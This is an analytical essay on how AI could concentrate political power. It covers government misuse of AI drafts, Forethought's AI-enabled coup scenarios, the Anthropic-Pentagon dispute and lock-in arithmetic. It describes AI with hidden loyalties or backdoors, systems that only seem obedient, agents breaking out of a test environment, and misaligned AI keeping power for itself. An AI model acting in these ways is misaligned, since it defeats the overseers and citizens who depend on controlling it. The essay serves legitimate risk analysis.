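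*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the mechanisms in two gradual scenarios, by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh. It notes that such accounts combine uninterrupted progress in AI with a gradual loss of human power. Both parts are open to doubt. People would keep much of their bargaining power if progress stopped while they still did some essential jobs, and a loss that took decades would give them that long to change the law.

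AI could help people notice the danger, since anyone with a capable assistant could ask how a proposed law would affect them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that noticing is not enough, because those who resist replacing people with AI will lose to those who do not. That may be true of a small firm in a competitive market, but it is less convincing for countries. Rich countries have kept bans on child labour and laws on paid holidays for generations, although some competitors had weaker rules.

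The economic part of the process has barely begun. Most businesses have been slow to adopt AI. There is little sign that the economy no longer needs people, and early effects on particular groups of workers would not be enough to show this. The scenario predicts that governments and businesses will become less responsive to people as they need them less, but nobody can test this until that need has fallen substantially.

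### Official decisions that AI has drafted or influenced

But governments have begun to give AI some of their own work. In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases spotted serious errors. Neals's opinion included invented quotations, and Wingate's order named parties who were not in the case. That October, both judges told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that someone on their staff had used AI for the draft, ChatGPT in one office and Perplexity in the other, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Both judges replaced the rulings and tightened their procedures. In the summer of 2025 the federal courts also issued interim guidance advising judges not to delegate decisions to AI.

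A divorce case in Georgia shows how AI text can become part of a court order even when the judge's office doesn't use AI. A lawyer drafted an order that cited cases that did not exist, and the trial judge signed it. The state's court of appeals said AI had probably invented the cases. The court cancelled the order in June 2025 and fined the lawyer.

The Department of Veterans Affairs came closer to letting AI make a choice. Early in 2025 an engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, wrote a program that used a language model to identify which of the department's contracts were "munchable", meaning the department could cancel them. ProPublica found that the program read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract and listed some contracts at $34 million that were worth as little as $35,000. The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts,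 and the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them by the time ProPublica published its findings in June. The department said its own staff had reviewed the decisions. The engineer agreed the program had made mistakes and said nobody should simply do what it recommended.

Hartzog and Silbey call DOGE a textbook example of how AI leads to institutional rot. But DOGE's leaders wanted to cut spending before they had the AI program, and the president had given them the authority to try. AI let a very small team go through contracts faster than experienced staff could have, but without understanding them.

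They also write that the Food and Drug Administration handed parts of its approval process to an AI system called Elsa, which staff said had invented studies. The agency's commissioner told CNN in July 2025 that using Elsa was voluntary, and staff described using it for work such as summaries and meeting notes. A false summary could still mislead a reviewer, but this gives Elsa much less influence than letting it approve a drug would.

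Rule-writing may change more. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Officials heard in a presentation that the model could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing, and the department's top lawyer said he wanted rules that were "good enough". The department had reportedly already used AI for one unpublished aviation rule. Officials remain responsible for the rules they issue, and in most cases the law requires them to publish a draft, consider public comments and defend the final rule in court. Those steps protect the public only if the people who take them understand the rule. If an agency used one model to write the draft and another to read the comments, it could complete every step without anyone thinking hard about the result.

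The largest American experiment with AI in benefits decisions began in January 2026, when Medicare, the public health insurer for older people, started a trial in six states. Private companies use AI to help decide in advance whether certain treatments are necessary. A licensed clinician has to confirm every refusal, so a person is responsible for it. But the companies earn a share of the money they save Medicare, which gives them a reason to prefer refusals. If the clinicians almost never overruled the software, and appeals regularly succeeded, the clinicians' approval would be a formality and the software would effectively determine who was refused.

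In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement and promised that it would free government contracts from corruption. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so legal authority remained with a person.

The clearest reversal happened in California. After the state's bar exam in February 2025, the State Bar disclosed that a contractor had used AI to help write 23 of the 171 scored multiple-choice questions. The California Supreme Court, which oversees the State Bar, had not known about this. It ordered a return to the national multiple-choice test for July, partly because of the AI use and partly because of serious software failures during the February exam. The court could go back because another organisation still produced the older test, and its writers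 had kept their skills and jobs.

None of these cases comes close to displacement. AI took over tasks, mostly drafting and sorting, while a person or public body stayed legally responsible. No court, agency or profession lost its purpose. In the two federal courts, judges' authority weakened temporarily because rulings that no judge had properly checked stood for about three weeks in New Jersey and a few days in Mississippi. The sample is biased, though, because reporters hear about AI drafts mainly when someone notices an embarrassing mistake, so it mostly misses good drafts and bad ones whose mistakes went unnoticed.

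In most of the cases, the people who found the errors were opposing lawyers, appeal judges and journalists, who worked outside the office that had made them. These outsiders may come to rely on the same few models as the officials they check. A lawyer who looks up an invented case in a legal database will find that it does not exist, whichever AI she uses. But she is much less likely to notice that a judge has misread a statute if her own model makes the same mistake.

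## How a small group could seize power with exclusive AI

A coup is a deliberate, illegal seizure of control over a state. Anyone attempting one has so far needed many other people to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove that need, so a very small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy.

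### Why coups have needed other people

Rulers depend on soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. Sometimes they refuse after a coup has apparently succeeded. In *46*, a podcast interview, Davidson told Filan (2025) that one military government in Ghana became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one.

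Plotters do not need most of the army on their side. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers want above all to avoid fighting one another, so each tries to join the side he expects to win. Suppose ten commanders all dislike the plotters, but each will obey whoever he thinks the other nine will obey. The plotters capture the radio station and announce that the senior generals support them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, all ten commanders may obey a government none of them wanted. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army can sometimes prevail in this way.

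The same reasoning usually protects the existing government, because soldiers who dislike it still expect their colleagues to arrest anyone who rebels. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin led his mercenaries towards Moscow. Few army units tried to stop them, but no large part of the army joined them, and he turned back within a day.

Military coups are very rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be. Davidson considers an executive coup more likely there, in which an elected leader gradually removes the limits that courts and legislatures place on him, as happened in Venezuela. Such a leader still needs supporters, and must give them reasons they can accept for each step.

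Suppose a plot needs 20 people, each of whom has a 90 per cent chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 do so is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If the plot needs only three people, the chance is about 73 per cent. Real accomplices influence one another, so these figures only illustrate why a plotter would want to rely on fewer people.

Copies of a single AI model would not decide independently. If one copy obeys an illegal order, most of the others probably will too. But if the developer has trained the model to refuse such orders reliably, a leader could face an entire workforce that refuses at once. Replacing people with AI therefore removes the check that human refusal provides only if the leader, or someone who supports him, can decide what the AI will refuse.

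### Loyal AI workforces and hidden loyalties

Forethought describes three ways in which advanced AI could make a coup easier.

| Risk factor | Who is best placed to exploit it | What has to happen first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI workforce loyal to one leader | A head of state, military commander or chief executive | An institution replaces people with AI that puts the leader's orders first |
| Hidden loyalty | The leaders of an AI company | An institution adopts AI that secretly serves someone outside its chain of command |
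| Exclusive access to capabilities useful for seizing power | Company executives or senior officials | A few people obtain much stronger AI than anyone who might stop them |

A leader could openly demand a loyal workforce. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country buys robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both him and the law, but don't clearly tell them what to do when the two conflict. Some robots carry out an illegal order.

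Davidson told Filan that this could work without a brilliant AI strategist, because the plan is obvious. He was not confident that American law would prohibit it. The Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's personal control of the military, but it has no rules for robot armies. The coup might succeed even if only a tenth of the robots supported it, as long as the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

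An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve its users while favouring one person's interests when it mattered. The danger is greatest where a company has already replaced much of its staff with AI, since fewer people could notice. It also increases if one company is so far ahead that no outsider has the skill to inspect its systems. Researchers have built experimental models with hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, so part of the idea works. Those experiments do not show that a company could hide a loyalty from determined outside testers, or pass it on reliably to later models.

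Filan asked why arms manufacturers, which already make dangerous weapons, do not stage coups. Davidson knew of no case in which one had. He said that a fighter plane needs a military-trained pilot, and that several competing manufacturers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would not need a pilot. If the manufacturers all relied on one company's AI to design and operate their weapons, buying from several of them would also protect the state much less.

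### From exclusive access to a coup

Exclusive access is the risk factor closest to the premise about privileged control. Forethought describes how access could narrow, first between companies and then inside one of them:

1. Rising costs leave few companies at the frontier. Forethought cites an estimate that by early 2027 the largest training run will cost more than $1 billion. A government might also merge the remaining companies' work into one national project.
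2. The leading project extends its lead, perhaps through research feedback. It could also buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or sabotage their work.
3. The project withholds its most dangerous capabilities from the public and releases the others late.
4. Access narrows inside the project. Many employees can now use models with few safeguards, but the company might end this for security reasons while its chief executive keeps full access. As AI replaces staff, fewer people know what he is doing with it.
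5. The people who still have access use it to gain power. They might develop autonomous weapons without employees who could report them, take over weapons that the armed forces already have, or get help with propaganda and with finding gaps in constitutional safeguards.
6. They use a limited force, or a series of legal manoeuvres, to convince everyone else that resistance is hopeless.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Costs have risen, but several companies still shared the frontier in late 2026. Forethought itself found that the number of organisations training the most expensive models had grown from four between 2000 and 2020 to more than 20 in the following years. The evidence for withholding is stronger, since both Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their full cyber capabilities from the public. There is little sign so far of the narrowing in step 4. More than two dozen people knew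 enough about the companies' unreleased models to describe them to Axios in November 2026, which would be unlikely if only the chief executives could use them.

Davidson is cautious about step 5. When Filan asked whether exclusive access alone would be enough for an executive coup, Davidson said it was "a lot less clear" than the route through loyal AI. He expected a plotter to use the access mainly for advice on placing loyal systems in the armed forces. Without those systems, the plotter would probably need superintelligent AI that could rapidly design powerful weapons and produce them in a small automated factory. Exclusive access therefore adds most to the danger when institutions are already handing important work to AI.

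### How many AI workers one project could have

Forethought expects a large workforce to be part of the advantage. It estimates that by 2030 one AI project could control the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers. The calculation has this form:

workers = (C / b) × h

Here C is the number of calculations the project's computers can perform each second, b is the number a human brain performs, and h adjusts for working hours. AI can work all 8,760 hours in a year, compared with about 1,800 for an average American worker, so h is nearly 5. The estimate assumes that AI will need no more calculations than the brain to do the same work.

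| | Low estimate | High estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculations per second in one brain | 10¹⁷ | 10¹³ |
| Copies the project could run | 1 million | 10 billion |
| Equivalent human workers | 5 million | 50 billion |

In both columns, the copies together perform 10²³ calculations per second, so the ten-thousandfold range comes entirely from uncertainty about the brain. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, so the project would need the equivalent of 100 million of them running at full speed. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would use 70 gigawatts, roughly a seventh of average American electricity consumption. Newer chips would need less power for the same work, but still a great deal for one project to obtain by 2030.

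The efficiency assumption may also be wrong in either direction. If AI needed 100 times as many calculations as a brain to do expert work, the range would fall to between 50,000 and 500 million workers. It would fall by the same factor if AI were as efficient as the brain but the plotters could divert only 1 per cent of the computing power without customers or colleagues noticing.

Forethought claims that such a project could put orders of magnitude more labour into military research, cyber offence and strategic planning than the whole world does now. About 20 million people worldwide work in research and development. The high estimate of the AI workforce is 2,500 times that number, which would easily support the claim, but the low estimate is only a quarter of it, or five million. Five million AI workers would outnumber the people in any one of these fields by more than 100 to one only if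 the field employed fewer than 50,000. Forethought adds that each AI worker might be ten or more times as productive as a person, but that is a further assumption.

A plot does not need numbers on this scale, since even 50,000 tireless experts would be far more than any conspirators could recruit in secret. The AI's ability to do the work matters much more than the number of copies, because a million copies of a poor strategist would probably produce many similar bad plans.

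### Which of these capabilities now exist

In April 2025, Forethought said that AI would not notably increase the risk of a coup until it had capabilities far beyond those of existing systems. Some of those capabilities have since begun to appear.

| Capability | Evidence by November 2026 | What is still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber offence | Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws and combined some into working attacks | Reliable success against well-defended targets such as military systems |
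| Persuasion | AI changed opinions more than elite debaters did in text conversations | Lasting effects, and evidence from real political campaigns |
| AI research | Anthropic's models improved almost twice as fast as before on one index | Full automation |
| Strategic planning | No comparably strong evidence | Success over months against capable opponents |
| Weapons and soldiers | Armed forces use drones with some autonomy | AI that designs weapons without human experts, and robots that can replace soldiers |

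In his interview with Filan, Davidson expected AI to learn strategic planning later than easily checked skills such as coding and mathematics. A political plan may take years to succeed or fail, and even then it is hard to know why, so developers have much less feedback for training a model.

The AI capabilities that have appeared so far would be most useful for disrupting an opponent or influencing voters. An executive who had a leading model in late 2026 would still need large numbers of soldiers and officials to cooperate, because the model could not yet replace them.

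### Whether rival companies would prevent a coup

If several companies have similar AI, each can help defend the state against the others. Forethought accepts much of this, saying that a coup would remain difficult if everyone had access to the best capabilities and that the risk is significantly higher with only one leading project. With several projects, an outside company could inspect a suspicious system, and armed forces could have one company's AI monitor another's.

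However, rivals can react only to what they know. A company might recognise a competitor's new product within days but never learn what the competitor's chief executive was doing with an unreleased model. Rivals also give less protection against a head of state, who has authority over every company in the country, as the American restrictions on both Anthropic and OpenAI showed in June 2026.

Fear of a coup could also weaken the protection that rivals provide. Some critics worry that a leader who takes the danger seriously will put allies in charge of the AI companies, or race to build the strongest system before an opponent does. The leader might sincerely believe that these steps would prevent a coup.

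Wider access also carries risk. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, some people concerned about coups argued that the spread of similar models would reduce the number of people needed to disrupt a state. A few plotters with little technical expertise could attack important computer systems at a critical moment, such as a disputed election, an attack that would previously have required a team of specialists.

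Disrupting a state is much easier than governing it, but Singh's account of coups suggests how disruption could help a small group come to govern. If an attack cut off communications, commanders who opposed a coup could not find out that they were in the majority. The plotters' announcement might then be the only one anybody heard.

This argument has limits. The defenders would have similar models, and software maintainers have already repaired many of the flaws that Mythos found. Plotters who shut down a power grid would also make enemies of the people they hoped to rule. Still, the argument is a good reason to doubt that spreading a dangerous capability always makes a coup less likely. Unrestricted access gives many more groups the means to cause a crisis, though a monopoly gives its holder an advantage over everyone else. Forethought recommends something between the two for the most dangerous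 capabilities.

### Physical force and the work of governing

AI would need machines that act in the physical world to occupy a parliament building. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, and that mass production could reduce this to less than $1. But no robot can yet do everything a soldier does, and building factories takes time.

Forethought replies that a coup may need only a small force, since some have succeeded with a few battalions, or perhaps a couple of thousand soldiers. Plotters with strong enough cyber capabilities might also seize control of the military's own machines. That would be possible only after the military had deployed many fully autonomous weapons, and only if those weapons shared enough flaws for someone to take over a large number at once.

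The lack of robots is a much greater obstacle for a company than for a head of state. A chief executive would have to build an army in secret or take one over, but a president already commands one and may only need its members to stand aside while he ignores a court. In Davidson's scenario, the president gains power gradually. He might use drones loyal to him to send protesters home without shooting anyone, and each step that went unpunished would make it clearer that no one could stop him.

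After seizing power, a group has to govern. Power stations, hospitals and ports need staff, and in Ghana a government that had taken power by force fell because it lacked the cooperation it needed. Forethought expects AI workers to make strikes ineffective, but AI would have to do physical work as well as office work. A group that seized power before AI could do both would still depend on the public, and might have to offer concessions or use the old methods of repression.

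### When the holder does not control the AI

A plot could also fail because the AI does not do what the plotters want. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026 while working on a task the company had given them, and a coup would require agents to do far more complicated work. Plotters who knew a system was unreliable would be foolish to put it in charge of an army.

Forethought agrees that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned. It is more concerned about a system that only seems obedient. The coup might then succeed, and the AI might later remove the new ruler, but citizens would still have lost their government.

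A plotter also has unusual difficulty checking his AI. An honest company can employ many people to look for bad behaviour in its AI, but someone planning a coup cannot let many people see what he has asked his to do. He would have few people to supervise the AI at the time he relied on it most.

Some people who have debated Forethought's work think a successful coup would be evidence that the AI was under control, because it could have kept the power but gave it to the person using it. Others answer that a human ruler might be useful to a misaligned system for a while, particularly in dealing with foreign governments. Either way, the difficulty of controlling AI is a reason to expect fewer coup attempts and more disastrous failures. It would rule coups out only if everyone with access to the AI recognised the difficulty.

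### Staff, courts and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him over the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and resigned, and the third official in line carried out the order. The refusals caused a public outcry that contributed to Nixon's resignation the following year. An obedient AI in the attorney general's position would have dismissed the prosecutor without causing that outcry.

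AI companies can also refuse a government's terms, as Anthropic did in 2026 while negotiating a contract worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, Anthropic wanted to prohibit the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

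TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that Anthropic argued current models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions by themselves, and that it worried about the effect of AI surveillance on civil liberties. The Pentagon replied that private companies should not dictate how the armed forces operate. That objection is serious even for someone who supports restricting both uses, because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's chief executive.

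The government first proposed treating Claude as essential to national security, then treated it as a threat. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its technology. Days later, he designated the company a risk to the military supply chain.

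| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| February 27 | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth tells military contractors to cut commercial ties with the company |
| March 26 | Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocks the designation but gives the government seven days to appeal |
| August 27 | Lin rules that the designation was unlawful |
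| September 25 | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds a separate designation by two votes to one |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. According to Mondaq, the Pentagon cited the company's dealings with the press in a memorandum as a reason for raising its risk level. Lin also found that Anthropic had no proper chance to respond. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

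The Washington case concerned a different legal rule. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not dispute Lin's conclusions, but held that the government did not need to prove that Anthropic had a bad motive. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

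After these rulings, Anthropic still had its two restrictions, and neither court had ordered it to provide Claude without them. A large company with good lawyers can therefore refuse the American military and survive, though it may lose the military's business. The refusal did not stop the military from looking for another developer with fewer objections, or immediately end its use of Claude. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, citing *The Washington Post*, reported in March that the Pentagon was still using the model in its bombing campaign in Iran.

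The courts were slow compared with a coup. Lin issued her first ruling about four weeks after the designation and her final one after six months. Plotters might need only a few days to convince the armed forces that they had won, and a court order would then matter only if soldiers still obeyed the court. The government in this dispute also argued its case before judges, so the dispute is weak evidence about what would happen under a leader who ignored them.

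The two courts also disagreed about a risk that bears directly on hidden loyalties. The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic could interfere with Claude once the armed forces depended on it. According to MeriTalk, Lin concluded that Anthropic had no back door into models running on national security systems and that its technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect. The Washington majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed, partly because Anthropic acknowledged building restrictions into the model.

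Anthropic could build a restriction into Claude that stops a president from using it against his opponents, but the same ability could let a company's leaders decide which orders an army follows. The Pentagon wanted to protect itself from a supplier with too much control, while Anthropic wanted to prevent uses of its model that it considered dangerous. The armed forces have to trust the company if they cannot inspect a model well enough to know what it will refuse. If they remove every restriction, the public has to trust whoever commands the armed forces.

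## Whether such a change would last

A group that seized power with AI could still lose it within a few years. The argument's last premise is that the change would last because it would be very hard to reverse. Nobody has seen a government run by AI, so the case for this premise rests on history, arithmetic and guesses about future technology.

### Lasting changes and temporary shocks

The term "trajectory change" comes from Beckstead's (2013) philosophy thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. Beckstead describes the world's trajectory as a rough summary of how the future unfolds, and suggests picturing it as a set of graphs showing wealth, happiness, the state of science and so on over time. A trajectory change alters the graphs themselves, whereas other actions help people soon afterwards or make the world move along the same graphs faster.

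If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have invented it later, so his main contribution was to make it arrive sooner. The US Constitution, by contrast, could easily have been a different document, and it still limits what American governments do.

A very large event may leave the trajectory much as it was. The Second World War left much of West Germany's industry in ruins, but the loss was a temporary shock, and output had passed its pre-war level by the early 1950s. The constitution West Germany adopted in 1949, by contrast, is still in force. A cyberattack that closed hospitals for a month would also be a temporary shock, however many people died. If the government responded with permanent surveillance of everyone, that could change the trajectory.

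Some arrangements last because they are hard to change. Beckstead's example is the QWERTY keyboard, which suited early typewriters and survived because so many people had learned to use it. Dependence on a dominant AI tool could persist for the same reason, especially once institutions had lost the staff who knew how to work without it. But people can relearn skills, so the dependence is more likely to last for decades than for centuries.

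### Significance, persistence and contingency

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill proposes three tests for the long-term importance of a change. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, define significance as the average value that a state of affairs adds per unit of time, and persistence as how long it lasts. Contingency is the extent to which it depends on a particular decision or event. The three multiply:

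long-term value = significance × persistence × contingency

The contingency of a change can be measured as the share of its duration in which it would not have existed otherwise. Suppose a ruler abolishes elections for 200 years, but someone else would have abolished them 20 years later with the same result. The ruler's decision made a difference for only 20 of the 200 years, so its contingency is 10 per cent.

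The official ideology of China's Qin dynasty did not last. In 221 BC the Qin conquered their last rival and imposed Legalism, a philosophy of strict laws and heavy punishments, while suppressing competing schools. This mattered a great deal to the people who lived under it, but the dynasty fell 15 years later and Confucianism became the new popular ideology. *What is value lock-in* says every later dynasty embraced Confucianism until 1912. Those dynasties kept much of the Qin system of administration, but not its official ideology.

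The abolition of slavery is MacAskill's main example of a lasting change. Wyman-McCarthy (2023) writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that for most of the eighteenth century, Britons who thought about the transatlantic slave trade at all would have considered it unalterable. A small group of activists in London began campaigning against it in the late 1780s. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833. No country's law now recognises the ownership of one person by another, although Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both imposed forced labour on millions, and forced labour continues today.

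It is harder to say whether abolition was contingent. The historian Christopher Brown told 80,000 Hours that people in many societies had questioned slavery, but that an enduring and successful moral campaign against it arose only once. Another historian, David Eltis, thinks the spread of liberal and free-market ideas in northwestern Europe made abolition very likely. The lack of a second campaign after the British one is weak evidence for Brown's view, since Britain's success left later societies less need to start their own. The lack of any such campaign in the thousands of years before it is stronger evidence for his view.

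Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that MacAskill credits moral persuasion with ending slavery and plays down revolution, war and payments to slave owners. In Haiti, enslaved people won their freedom by revolt. If revolts would have ended slavery elsewhere too, abolition depended less on a few campaigners in London. The objection also matters for AI, because a government that could use AI to reliably prevent revolts would remove one of the ways people have corrected terrible moral mistakes.

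### How AI could preserve a political arrangement

Rulers have struggled to control what happens after their deaths. The Spanish dictator Francisco Franco chose Prince Juan Carlos as his successor and expected him to continue the regime. After Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos supported a move to democracy, and Spain had a democratic constitution by 1978.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in* (2022) that institutions built on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue a goal for at least millions of years, provided that they had enough power to defend themselves. AGI means AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as people can and do them at least as well. A ruler could store a detailed statement of his goals in such a system, and they would not change gradually, as beliefs do when people teach them to their children.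 Copies of the system could do the work of officials and soldiers, and would not grow old or need heirs.

In their definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in when people were notably uncertain how it would turn out in the long run and that uncertainty then falls sharply. This covers arrangements that a ruler could change at any time but almost certainly never will, as well as those that nobody can escape.

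Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, gives a more concrete version. He imagines a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI control of the state, or designs all police and military machines to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building machines that do not.
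3. It stores copies in several places, so that no single attack can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to letting Americans ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. He adds that rulers might live indefinitely, perhaps as digital copies of themselves. They might also choose the preferences of the people and AI systems that came after them, and a dictator would not need to spy on subjects designed to approve of him.

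Some of these proposals are much more plausible than others. Anyone with an AI model's file can already copy the model exactly. Nobody can yet make a model reliably pursue a complicated goal in every situation, and copying a human mind is far beyond present science.

### The arithmetic of persistence

If a regime has the same chance h of losing power every year, its chance of lasting n years is

(1 − h)ⁿ

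| Yearly chance of being overturned | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A regime with a 5 per cent risk of falling each year will almost certainly be gone within a century, whereas one with a 0.1 per cent risk will probably survive. The last premise therefore depends on whether AI can cut the risk about fiftyfold.

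AI would have to reduce nearly every source of risk to do that. Suppose the 5 per cent yearly risk comes in equal parts from succession struggles, revolts, disobedient soldiers, economic failure and foreign attack. If AI eliminated all of these except foreign attack, the yearly risk would fall to about 1 per cent, and the regime would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century.

However, the risk of losing power need not be low at the start. MacAskill describes rulers who can expect to hold power for ten years and who use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". If each period is twice as long as the one before, and the rulers have a 95 per cent chance of surviving each one, they have a 74 per cent chance of lasting six periods, or 630 years. If the yearly risk stayed at its initial level of about 0.5 per cent, their chance of lasting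 that long would be 4 per cent. But this only works if the rulers keep finding better methods of control before their opponents find ways around the old ones.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk that a regime ends also makes a long-lasting regime more likely than the average risk would imply. Suppose 5 per cent and 0.1 per cent are equally plausible. The regime would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting a century at the higher risk and a 90 per cent chance at the lower, which averages to about 46 per cent. Using the average risk of 2.55 per cent would give only about 8 per cent, which is wrong because the regime has one risk or the other. Anyone who dismisses lock-in therefore has to be fairly confident that AI cannot reduce the yearly risk to around 0.1 per cent.

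### What could still overturn it

A regime that controls everyone at home can still lose to a competitor abroad. MacAskill's plan begins with a dominant power, which he expects because rapid AI progress might turn a small lead into a decisive advantage, but that expectation is doubtful. He also suggests that rival states could use AI to enforce a permanent treaty. Each would have to verify what the other's military systems would do, and nobody can yet inspect a model that well. A regime might also survive if defence became so much easier than attack that every state kept what it had. In the past, castles and trenches gave defenders such an advantage only until attackers learned to overcome them.

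Errors in the enforcing system could also end the arrangement. Extra copies of the system would protect well against accidental loss. If ten copies each had an independent 1 per cent chance of destruction, the chance of losing all ten would be one in a hundred billion billion. But every copy would share any mistake in the original goal. The system would also have to apply its constitution to situations its designers never imagined. Without learning, it might apply the rules absurdly, but learning could change how it interpreted them. Checking with the original system would help only partly, because it would have no information about the new situation.

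If the system stopped following its founders' wishes, that would not necessarily restore freedom. The system might keep power for itself, in which case civilization's course would still be changed even though the founders had failed.

Rulers may also change their minds. MacAskill accepts that a global dictator might give up power or think carefully about his values, but considers this less likely when nobody can argue with him. MacAskill also thinks people who become dictators are more likely than the average person to be sadistic or narcissistic. A ruler who feared changing his mind could order the system to ignore his later instructions, or eventually use technology to make his beliefs unshakeable. Only an extremely confident ruler would do this, but there have been many zealots in history.

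New technology has disrupted many governments, and MacAskill himself forecasts an extraordinary amount of it. He expects the disruption to end once society has discovered nearly everything it can. Before then, if a century of progress happened in a decade, a regime would face ten years' worth of surprises every year, and a 1 per cent annual chance of technological upheaval would become almost 10 per cent. The regime could ban research, but then it would fall behind any competitor that did not.

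Forecasts over centuries are very hard to test. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) criticises MacAskill for never offering a measure of how malleable a society is, or thorough evidence that the present is unusually malleable. Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, wrote in *Weak point in “most important century”* that his own discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". The 2022 paper by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argues for the idea much more carefully, but it mostly addresses whether lock-in would be technically feasible, not whether anyone would succeed in bringing it about.

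In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variation in how valuable the future could be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking power from humanity. This is his personal judgement and is not derived from data. He argues that past change does not guarantee future change, in reply to people who think the effects of present actions will fade. His comparison is with a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while, then settles in one slot. The comparison shows that lock-in is possible, but we do not know that politics slows down as a roulette wheel does.

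The last premise is easier to defend over shorter periods. A loss of political freedom that lasted 200 years would be a disaster for many generations, even if it had no effect on anyone living a million years later. It would have an even chance of lasting that long if the risk of it ending were about 0.35 per cent each year. Permanent lock-in would require a far lower risk.

### Using privileged control to keep options open

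Privileged control could also prevent a bad outcome from becoming permanent. A holder might use a lead to stop a more ruthless group from seizing power, or to give legislatures time to make decisions they would otherwise have to rush. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) suggests postponing irreversible decisions, and says that a permanent world government, the legal rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space could all become locked in after AGI. Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025) includes explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. For example, two governments might agree on rules for AI that expire after ten years unless both renew them.

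The Roman Republic gave one man emergency powers in a similar way. A dictator normally served for no more than six months, and for about three centuries dictators gave up the office as expected. Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both had armies more loyal to them than to the Republic, so other people could no longer enforce the time limit.

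Even if the holder of privileged AI had good intentions, other people would therefore need to be able to see what the holder was doing and take the power away on the agreed date. Courts, legislatures and rival companies would need to stay skilled and independent enough to do this, and the AI must not be personally loyal to the holder. The holder would also need reliable control of the AI, because they may be unable to keep a promise to hand over power if the system does not comply.

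Even a holder who sincerely meant to give up control would have reasons to delay. Some danger will usually seem to justify one more year in charge, and repeated extensions could produce the same lock-in that the holder meant to prevent. MacAskill notes that keeping power helps people protect whatever they value. Democrats and fascists alike may fear that the other side will take over if they step down.

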